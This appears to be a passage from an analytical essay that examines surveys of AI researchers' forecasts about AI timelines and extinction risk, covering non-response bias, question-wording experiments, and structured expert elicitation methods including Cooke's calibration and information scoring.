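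That figure is a reasonable upper limit on the number of specialists, but people who aren't specialists can also be worried. The next answer down, "a lot", meant that the person had thought enough to have their own views. If the counts in the paper's appendix are right, the two answers together account for about 40% of respondents. We don't know the figure for non-respondents, so we can't tell whether 40% is high for the field.

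A related worry is that recipients recognise the organisers and guess what the survey is about. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Every combination got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. Even a careful comparison of response rates might miss bias in the answers, because a logo associated with AI risk could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

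Sceptics who deliberately avoid the survey are the hardest group for Grace to rule out. In 2024 the organisers provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". AI Impacts takes this as a hint that opinions could account for about 10% of non-response, but thinks even that is unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small.

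A rough check using the 2023 answers assumes that some non-respondents refused because they disapproved of the survey, that all these objectors would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If objectors are 10% of non-respondents, 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. It would fall below 5% if objectors made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. Two of the 12 replies came from objectors, which is 17%, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from 2% to 48%. Grace's conclusion is plausible, since surely not every objector would have given such a low answer, but these 12 replies provide little support for it.

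Some critics think the organisers may have wanted results that would please their funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, paid for the research. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to create some. A stronger answer is that the organisers registered their analysis plan in advance and released the anonymised data, so outsiders can check whether they chose a convenient analysis. Neither step addresses the choice of questions, which is a separate issue from who answered them.

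Grace also compares ESPAI with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. She says they don't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and weren't transparent about how they selected their population. The last point seems overstated, since they describe how they compiled their list. The exclusions are also less damning than they sound, since ESPAI's organisers later removed 23% of their own 2024 replies, though only to correct the mailing error.

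The difference in response rates means that ESPAI's results are less biased if the correlation between answering and opinion was about the same in both surveys. If instead worried people were the same number of times more likely than others to answer each survey, the two are equally biased. ESPAI's organisers clearly worked harder to avoid bias, and it would be surprising if payment and reminders had no effect on who answered. But the two response rates don't show whether ESPAI's results are less biased, or by how much.

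What the other 85% think therefore remains unknown. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. Suppose a higher payment raised the response rate from 15% to 30%, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 9% to 8%. The additional respondents would then have a mean of 7%, and the mean among people who still hadn't answered might well be even lower. If the overall mean stayed at 9%, it would be much easier to believe that non-respondents are similar to respondents.

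Such a survey needn't cost more. Paying 2,778 respondents $50 each costs about $139,000. The same money would pay 1,390 people $100 each, which would be a response rate of 35% if the organisers invited only 4,000 authors, chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.02, the non-response error would fall from 2.4 points to 1.4. The random error would be somewhat larger with the smaller sample, about the same size as the remaining non-response error, but it is easy to calculate and report. It is unknown whether $100 would persuade 35% of authors to take part.

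### Researchers who never get an invitation

Even a 100% response rate would leave out everyone who isn't on the mailing list. An engineer who spent 2022 training a commercial model and published nothing was not invited to the 2023 round, even if they knew the technology well.

The list probably misses a larger share of researchers at frontier laboratories, which publish less than they used to, than at universities. Low response rates add to the shortage. If laboratory staff are half as likely as other researchers to be on the list, and those listed respond at the 10% rate of industry researchers in general, their share of respondents would be only about a third of their share of all researchers.

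The industry researchers who answered in 2023 were only slightly more hopeful than academics. Their median probability for extremely good outcomes was about 13%, compared with 10% for academics, and both groups had a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. But "industry" covers everyone from bank analysts to chip designers, so these medians may not reflect the views of people who build the most advanced models.

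Two surveys from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, indicate how far the expectations of an AI company's staff can be from other people's. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and weighted the results to represent the country, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic itself polled the 1,334 staff members.

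Anthropic surveyed its own employees and has an interest in the result. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian article on the study, points out that the value of AI companies depends largely on expectations of what AI will be able to do. Employees may feel pressure to sound confident when their employer asks. People who expect rapid progress also have more reason to join such a company, so the gap between employees and the public doesn't show that working there taught them anything the public doesn't know.

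The two groups agreed much more about the present. According to TecnoAndroid, about a quarter of each thought that an existing AI system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The article argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, the groups should also differ about what AI can do today. This point is fair but not decisive, because staff who have watched several generations of models improve from the inside may have learned more about how fast AI is improving than about what it can do now.

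Experience with AI accounts for some of the difference. The surveys asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Of the Americans who had never tried AI tools, 28% thought AI would be able to do at least seven of the eight by 2030. The share was 56% among those who regularly used AI at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff. Occupation accounts for less of it. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, or 40% if they used it regularly. The average for Anthropic's staff was 75%.

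Some of the staff's other beliefs were closer to the public's. Sacher and colleagues found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. The staff didn't expect to lose their own jobs soon, though. NDTV reports that 95% thought Anthropic would have more employees within a year.

These results are only indirect evidence about the researchers missing from ESPAI. Anthropic's staff include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, and they were compared with the general public, not with AI researchers elsewhere. Conference authors know more about AI than most Americans, so the gap between them and lab researchers is probably smaller than 52 points, but nobody appears to have asked both groups the same questions.

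Even a gap that large would have a limited effect on a figure for the whole field. The error from incomplete coverage is the missing group's share of the field multiplied by the difference in opinion. If laboratory researchers were 5% of the field and the survey missed all of them, a 52-point gap would shift the result by 2.6 points. ESPAI can therefore give a reasonable picture of AI researchers in general and still be a poor guide to what people at the leading laboratories expect.

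## Experiments on question wording

The results would depend on how the organisers worded the questions even if every invited researcher had answered. The effect of wording is easier to measure than the effect of non-response. Organisers can give two versions of a question to two random groups and compare the answers, but they have no answers from people who never replied.

### Why random assignment works

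Suppose respondent $i$ would answer $a_i$ to one version of a question and $b_i$ to another. A survey can't reliably measure both, because people who have just answered one version will try to be consistent on the other. But if the survey software picks each person's version at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, such as seniority, optimism and knowledge of the subject. The difference between the two mean answers, $\bar a-\bar b$, then estimates the average effect of the wording. Comparing two separate surveys gives much weaker evidence, because the people, dates and definitions usually differ too.

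Self-selection doesn't bias the comparison, because everyone accepted the same invitation before the software assigned them a version of the question. But the estimate applies only to people who respond, and those who ignored the email might be more or less sensitive to wording.

The groups can still end up different if one version loses more answers than the other. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues removed answers that were incomplete or logically impossible, such as a chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that falls as the years pass. They removed up to about 1,350 of 17,793 answers about milestones, and one of their rules applied only to fixed-years questions. For HLMI they kept 875 fixed-probabilities answers and 837 fixed-years answers, so losses were probably similar for the two versions.

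A question-wording experiment can show that wording affects answers, but not which wording comes closer to what respondents believe or whether they had a settled belief before someone asked.

### Dates or probabilities

In the 2023 survey, a random half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years throughout, and the other half gave years for a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%). For HLMI the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (Other milestones used 50 years as the last date. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, which the organisers kept for consistency.)

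Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the averaged curve reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, it reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The published figure of 24 years comes from pooling the two groups. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 round, calls the two versions "logically equivalent" but found differences between them in every prediction question and in pilot studies. It averaged the two because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate.

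The 17-year difference between the versions is larger than the 13-year shift in the pooled date between 2022 and 2023. But the shift also appears in the fixed-probabilities answers alone. After setting aside the most extreme of these answers, Grace and colleagues found that the average date for a 50% chance was 12.5 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

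Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report the same experiment from the 2019 survey of conference authors. One group answered "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years? 20 years? 50 years?" The other group answered "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" and then the same for 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's 50% date, and the coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.570. They describe this as timelines "57% shorter", but a coefficient on a logarithmic scale has to be converted first:

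$$e^{-0.570}\approx0.57.$$

The fixed-probabilities group's timelines were therefore about 43% shorter than the other group's, with a 95% interval of 17% to 61% based on the reported standard error of 0.195. Converted the same way, the 2016 survey's coefficient of −0.34 means timelines were 29% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues warn that none of the significant results in their regressions would remain significant under Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests at once. The framing result has a p-value of about 0.004, and a correction for the model's 16 predictors would require about 0.003. This caveat matters less for the framing result than for the others, because the framing result did not come from a search through many variables. Zhang and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction.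 The 2023 survey found one too.

The wording can affect whether opinion seems to have changed. Zhang and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 people who took part in both surveys and saw the same version of the questions each time. The change was statistically significant among those asked fixed-years questions (p = 0.03) but not among those asked fixed-probabilities questions (p = 0.86). Each group contained only a couple of dozen people, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but whether a survey with only one version found a significant change could have depended on which version it used.

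Nobody has established why the two versions produce different dates. Respondents may take hints from the numbers in the question. Asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will. Someone who sees a 30% chance that HLMI ever arrives can easily express this in the fixed-years version, but in the other version they would have to write "never" for the 50% and 90% dates. The analysts accepted such answers and recorded them as 100 million years, but many respondents may have typed a large number of years instead.

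Some respondents may also misread the fixed-years version. The three probabilities should be cumulative, so the figure for 20 years includes the first ten. Someone who thinks they must add up to 100% might write 20%, 30% and 50%, meaning that HLMI is certain to arrive within 40 years and has an even chance of arriving within 20. The analysts would read those numbers as an even chance within 40 years. Grace and colleagues removed answers that summed to 100% only if the same person had also answered some question with falling probabilities, so some of these misreadings may remain in the data.

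Curve fitting could also contribute. If a respondent in the fixed-years group gives a 20% chance within 40 years, the date when the chance reaches 50% has to come from the fitted curve, and it may be very late. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group state that date directly. The public data allow a check without curves, by comparing the share of the fixed-years group who gave at least a 50% chance within 20 years with the share of the fixed-probabilities group whose 50% date was at most 20 years away. If people had settled beliefs and understood the questions, the two shares would be about equal.

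Comparisons with surveys that used only one version of the question need care. Müller and Bostrom asked only for dates at fixed probabilities. Their overall median would probably have been later than 2040 if they had asked half of their respondents for probabilities at fixed dates instead.

### Tasks or occupations

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. The survey assigned the two questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents can't explain the 69-year gap.

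The two dates look incoherent because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Let $H(t)$ be the chance of HLMI by year $t$ and $L(t)$ the chance of FAOL by the same year. Then

$$L(t)\ge H(t)\quad\text{for every }t,$$

so FAOL should reach 50% no later than HLMI. Someone might object that a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding what to do next and dealing with whatever comes up. But these are tasks as well, and HLMI covers every task.

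Different people answered the two questions, so the results don't show that any individual contradicted themselves. But because the groups were random, many respondents would presumably have given inconsistent answers if they had seen both questions and not noticed the connection.

The two questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation", because only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Anyone who expects a serious war or economic collapse should therefore give a later date for FAOL. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. The HLMI curve is at 50% in 2047. The averaged FAOL curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so suppose it is at 20% in 2047. Even if a disruption ruled out automation completely, respondents would have to think one was 60% likely by 2047 for the instruction to explain the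 whole difference, since $0.4\times50\%=20\%$.

The preceding questions also differed. People in the FAOL group first predicted when machines could fully automate four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be fully automated, and gave a date for it. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). So when they reached the FAOL question, they had already thought of a particular difficult job and given a date for it. People in the HLMI group had no such prompt and may have imagined something vaguer, like a very capable general system.

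Results from 2016 suggest that naming a last occupation doesn't fully explain the inconsistency in forecasts. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109 years. Those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and 124 years. HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does, so these forecasts are inconsistent even though only one job was named. Researchers may find it easier to imagine a machine that does "every task" than one that does their own work.

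In the same 2016 figures, the Asian group expected all occupations to be automated in 104 years, five years before it expected AI researchers' work to be automated, even though AI research is itself an occupation. The group was small, and both dates lie far beyond the period the fixed-years questions covered, so the inconsistency may come from the curve fitting.

Random assignment shows that the HLMI and FAOL questions, together with everything that came before them, produce very different dates. It can't separate the effects of the wording, the instruction about disruption and the earlier questions, because the organisers changed all three together. A future round could separate them by randomly assigning people to eight groups, covering each version of the question with and without the instruction, and with and without the earlier questions about particular jobs. Roughly 2,500 people answered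 one question or the other in 2023. The same number would give about 300 people per group, enough to detect an effect anywhere near 69 years.

Definitions matter less than one might expect, at least between surveys. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents when *human-level* machine intelligence would arrive. Their definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the 2016 ESPAI required every task, so it should have produced an earlier date. Instead, the forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 data by the same method. Respondents may have paid little attention to the definition, or a general shift towards later dates may have cancelled out its effect. It is unclear which explanation is right, because the surveys took place three years apart with mostly different people.

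The third way of estimating a date didn't ask for a prediction. It extrapolated from past progress in each respondent's own area of AI and gave a median of 19 years. Suppose someone has seen 25% of the distance to human level covered in five years. At the same speed, the whole distance would take 20 years and the rest would take 15. The paper's formula, time divided by the fraction covered, gives the time for the whole distance. If the analysts didn't subtract the years already worked, the remaining time would be shorter than 19 years, perhaps by about five years, the median time respondents had spent in their area.

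The result is much closer to the HLMI date than to the later FAOL date, which somewhat favours the HLMI date, but the projection concerns a different event. Some areas of AI are goals, such as speech recognition, while others are methods, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Machines might do everything people can while most methods remain far from "human level", or most areas might reach it while some important task that belongs to none of them remains unsolved. Grace and colleagues argue only that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own area to reach human level far earlier or later than AI in general.

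### Extinction in four wordings

In 2023, respondents first gave a probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes of HLMI, then got one of three more direct questions. The general version asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a comparably lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

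| Wording, 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second question, about losing control of AI systems, got slightly higher answers than the general one. It should have got lower ones, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. The four-point difference in the last column could be chance, since its margin of error is nearly five points, but the question about losing control also had the higher median in 2022. People often find a detailed story more believable than a general statement that includes it, and naming a mechanism may have this effect. It may also remind respondents of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

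As expected, the 100-year limit lowered the share, and the six-percentage-point difference is probably not due to chance alone. A small effect makes sense if respondents think most of the danger would come within a century anyway.

The "extremely bad" option got a lower probability than the direct questions, although it seems to cover at least as much and applies only if HLMI exists. The means were 9% for this option and about 16% for the general question, a larger difference than between the medians. One explanation is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to better outcomes, while a direct question brings only the disaster to mind. Another is that some people put disempowerment under "on balance bad", because the only example given for "extremely bad" is extinction. This comparison isn't a randomised experiment, since everyone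 saw the five outcomes first and one of the direct questions near the end.

AI Impacts concludes that the median is at least 5% whichever question is used, which is a fair conclusion for these four wordings. But the share of respondents giving at least 10% varies from 38% to 51%, so whether "most researchers" see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe depends on which question a writer picks.

Some changes of wording have no visible effect. In 2023 the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half of the respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half also saw a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. There was no detectable difference between the groups (p = 0.56), even though the extra example might have appealed to people who care about present-day harms.

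### Whether "5%" means 5%

All four wordings asked for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether the percentage format itself causes problems. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) team found a possible problem with that format when it surveyed members of the public, all college graduates. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the chance of AI causing extinction in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that answers to the differently worded questions were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, with much lower estimates after the examples. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

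The XPT team both added examples and changed the answer format, so either could have caused the difference. The examples may have given people a useful sense of scale, or they may have acted as anchors, numbers that pull answers towards them even when irrelevant. The "1 in X" format makes it as easy to write 1 in a million as 1 in a hundred, whereas a percentage box encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100.

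Researchers might have the same difficulty, and an answer of "5%" could just mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% stood for a minuscule chance, the many answers of 10% or 50% would be hard to interpret. The effect has appeared only once as far as she knows, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. People who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI have presumably had more chances to compare it with other unlikely events, yet they give similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

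Her first reason is a convincing argument against rounding but not against anchoring. A respondent with no number in mind picks a figure that sounds suitably small rather than rounding one, and when the question asks for a percentage, that figure could well be 5. Her last reason is weak because people who are already worried are more likely to think about the subject. She also concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, though correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely affect the mean.

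About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones in 2023 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though a milestone can't be less likely to have been reached by a later date than by an earlier one. The small share of such errors suggests that most respondents understood the format, but it doesn't show that they could judge whether a risk is 5% or 0.05%.

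The organisers could easily test this directly in the next round by showing the lightning example to a random half of those who get the general extinction question. With about 650 people in each half, even a modest effect would be visible. If the median stayed near 5%, the public result would be much less worrying for ESPAI. If it fell to one in a million, that would mean many of the researchers had no stable estimate to report.

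### Answer categories

A survey's answer options can hide its agreement with other surveys. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, polled AAAI fellows, researchers honoured for long records of achievement. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni presented the results as a correction to Müller and Bostrom's survey.

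The two surveys are easier to reconcile than that title suggests. "More than 25 years" from 2016 means any time after 2041. The most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of machines that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is much harder to achieve, so a researcher who agreed with that median would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, as would someone who expected superintelligence in 500 years. The quarter who said "never" do disagree, and a median date tends to hide that.

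Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that many experts are worried, and that the case for concern doesn't depend on superintelligence being close. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but he used the answers to conclude that experts see no threat. A respondent who expected it in 40 years and thought it might be disastrous would have counted as support for that conclusion.

Answer categories can also influence probability estimates. The median ESPAI respondent gave the "intelligence explosion" argument an "about even chance" (41–60%), the middle of five bands. Other questions, which asked for numbers, had much lower medians of 20% for dramatically faster technological progress within two years of HLMI and 10% for AI vastly better than humans at all professions in the same period. People who are unsure may be drawn to the middle of a list. But the argument allowed up to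 five years, and respondents had just read a case for it, so the difference may have little to do with the bands.

### Asking about other people's answers

Surveys can also change the question by asking researchers to predict what their colleagues will say. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) did this with scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. This lets the organisers score the forecasts without deciding themselves which scenario came true.

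The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, first reported these figures in 2025 as the chances that the scenarios would happen. Readers raised two objections. The first was that the closest of three descriptions may still match reality poorly. Panelists could choose the rapid scenario in 2030 because AI had made enormous progress in research, even if it had cured no cancers.

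The second objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who is 99% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose a scenario and one who is 51% sure would both answer "30%".

Let $V$ be the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario, and suppose a forecaster's average expectation for $V$ is 23%. If the forecaster thinks the panel will be unanimous, $V$ must be 0 or 1, and the chance that everyone chooses the rapid scenario is indeed 23%. If the forecaster is sure that the panel will split with exactly 23% choosing it, the chance that at least half do so is zero. That chance can also be higher than 23%. It is greatest when $V$ is always either 0 or one half, which gives

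$$P(V\ge\tfrac12)\le\frac{0.23}{0.5}=46\%.$$

The panelists gave only the expected share, so the same answer is compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed its report and announcement. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The data did not change, but the figure, as now described, is not comparable with ESPAI's probabilities or with a company leader's prediction of human-level AI by a certain year. To allow such a comparison, LEAP could ask a random half of the panel for their own probability that the rapid scenario will be the closest match, and ask the other half the original question.

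## How structured expert elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation aims to get the best available estimate of an uncertain quantity, and a fair statement of how uncertain it is, from a small group of chosen people. A survey of conference authors, by contrast, tries to find out what a field thinks. Organisations use elicitation when they have to make a decision before the data exist. It has informed decisions about the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, want people to distinguish it sharply from surveys. They advise against quantifying uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply.

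### From the question to the answer

The organisers start by defining a quantity that someone could check, at least in principle. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing an imaginary experiment that would settle the question. For example, experts on a volcano could be asked how many millimetres of ash will fall on a particular town next year, rather than how serious the risk is. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about things the experts might observe directly. A doctor could be asked how many patients out of a hundred recover, rather than for the parameter of a statistical model.

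Experts have to answer in numbers, since words like "likely" are too vague. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes a test with senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude from one to another.

The next step is choosing the experts. Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, wants the panel to include every major school of thought rather than be a representative sample. A view held by one researcher in fifty might get one seat out of ten, so the panel's spread of opinion can't be used to estimate the field's. The health-care guidance recommends favoring knowledge of the subject over training in statistics, so the experts need some training in probability.

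Much of the training is meant to reduce overconfidence. Morgan summarises 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time but were consistently too narrow.

Experts who give a best guess first may anchor on it when they give a range, so Morgan asks for the extremes first. In his example, a colleague estimates that the drive to the airport will take at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum and the chances of exceeding various times, and finally for the best estimate.

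The interviewer also asks the experts to explain their answers. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the result and changes the answer. More often, the expert knows about it but distrusts the instrument that produced it. Sharing these reasons lets the rest of the panel see whether a disagreement comes from the evidence or from a misread question, and the experts can then revise their answers. Misreadings are a problem in clinical trials, where some experts often complete the task remotely, according to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025).

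Finally, the organisers may combine the answers. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this "a very common and rather severe mistake". Averaging the experts' probability distributions, as ESPAI does, keeps both possibilities and gives a range of about 0 to 11.

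Combining the experts' answers also requires deciding how much weight to give each expert. Equal weights treat everyone as equally knowledgeable. Weights based on experts' ratings of themselves reward self-promotion, and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) cites evidence that women rate their own expertise lower than men do. Morgan usually prefers not to combine answers. If experts rely on different theories, the average may represent nobody's view, and readers learn more from seeing the range of answers.

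Even in quick elicitations, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires most of these steps, including a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence and precautions against bias.

### Four methods

The main methods differ in how much the experts interact and in who produces the final answer.

In the Delphi method, which Firschein and colleagues used in their 1973 study, experts see only an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds. Nobody knows who gave which answer, so experts' reputations have less influence. But, as *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods* points out, anonymous methods also prevent organisers from checking whether everyone understood the questions.

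The Sheffield framework brings experts together with a facilitator. According to *Had enough of experts?* (2024), participants first get a primer in probability and statistics. They may then use the "roulette" method, in which each person places chips in bins, such as 0–10 and 10–20, to show how likely each range is. With 20 chips, each chip represents 5%, so the method is easy to understand but poorly suited to very small probabilities. The group then discusses how their distributions differ and tries to agree on a single one.

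IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI risk and clearly describes the steps. Experts study the background material and make private estimates with written reasons. The organisers summarise these estimates, and the experts discuss them. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these by a formula. Nobody has to agree with the group, which is the main difference from the Sheffield framework.

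Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers, or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. Experts may discuss the subject beforehand, but each answers alone. Organisers can combine this method with others, and *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that IDEA panels commonly use Cooke's weights in their last step.

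| Method | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Summary of the last round |
| Sheffield | Discussion with a facilitator | One distribution the group accepts |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Formula applied to the second estimates |
| Classical model | Optional discussion, then private answers | Average weighted by scores on test questions |

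### How Cooke scores an expert

For each test question, the expert gives three estimates and thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them. These estimates create four ranges, and if the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Let $p_k$ be these expected shares, $s_k$ the observed shares and $N$ the number of test questions. In Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the mismatch is

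$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where an empty range adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which assumes that the questions are independent and is only approximate when there are few of them.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions. Anna's observed shares are 10%, 40%, 50% and 0%, so

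$$T=20\left(0.1\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.05}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.45}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.45}\right)\approx1.50,$$

and her score is about 0.68. Ben's shares are 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. Half of the true values fell outside the ranges that he was 90% sure of. His $T$ is 10.62 and his score is about 0.014.

An expert could get a decent calibration score with very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which measures how concentrated the estimates are. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's estimates and the true value, and extend it a little at both ends. If $r_k$ is the share of this interval that an expert's range $k$ takes up, the information score for the question is

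$$I=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}.$$

Suppose the whole interval is 0 to 100. An expert who estimates 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one who estimates 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, gets 1.15. The true value affects this score only if it lies outside everyone's estimates and stretches the interval, so a confident expert gets a high score even when wrong.

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their average information score. Calibration matters far more, because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands. Even if Ben's ranges were narrow enough to give him twice Anna's information score, she would still get about 24 times his weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

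A low score like Ben's is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, but differences between high scores mean little. An expert with perfectly accurate probabilities is about equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts could score 0.8 and 0.2 by luck, giving the first four times the weight of the second. With ten questions, nobody can score above 0.83, because matching the expected shares exactly would require half a true value in each outer range.

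In a collection of studies since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts scored at least 0.05, a level that about 95% of perfectly calibrated experts should reach. Some of the others may have been unlucky, because test questions often depend on the same underlying cause, such as the oil price, and the formula doesn't allow for one surprise making several answers wrong at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on 100 strongly related questions. With ten questions, which is closer to the usual number, at most 14% did, so dependence probably can't explain why almost three quarters of the real experts scored below 0.05.

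### Do earned weights improve forecasts?

Cooke's weights would look good if organisers tested them on the same questions they had used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an early comparison and adds that the comparison used Cooke's own measure of success.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) address the first part of the objection by holding back a fifth of the questions. In a study with ten test questions, for example, they calculated the weights from eight and scored the combined forecast on the other two, repeating this for all 45 pairs. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance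 weights did better in 42.

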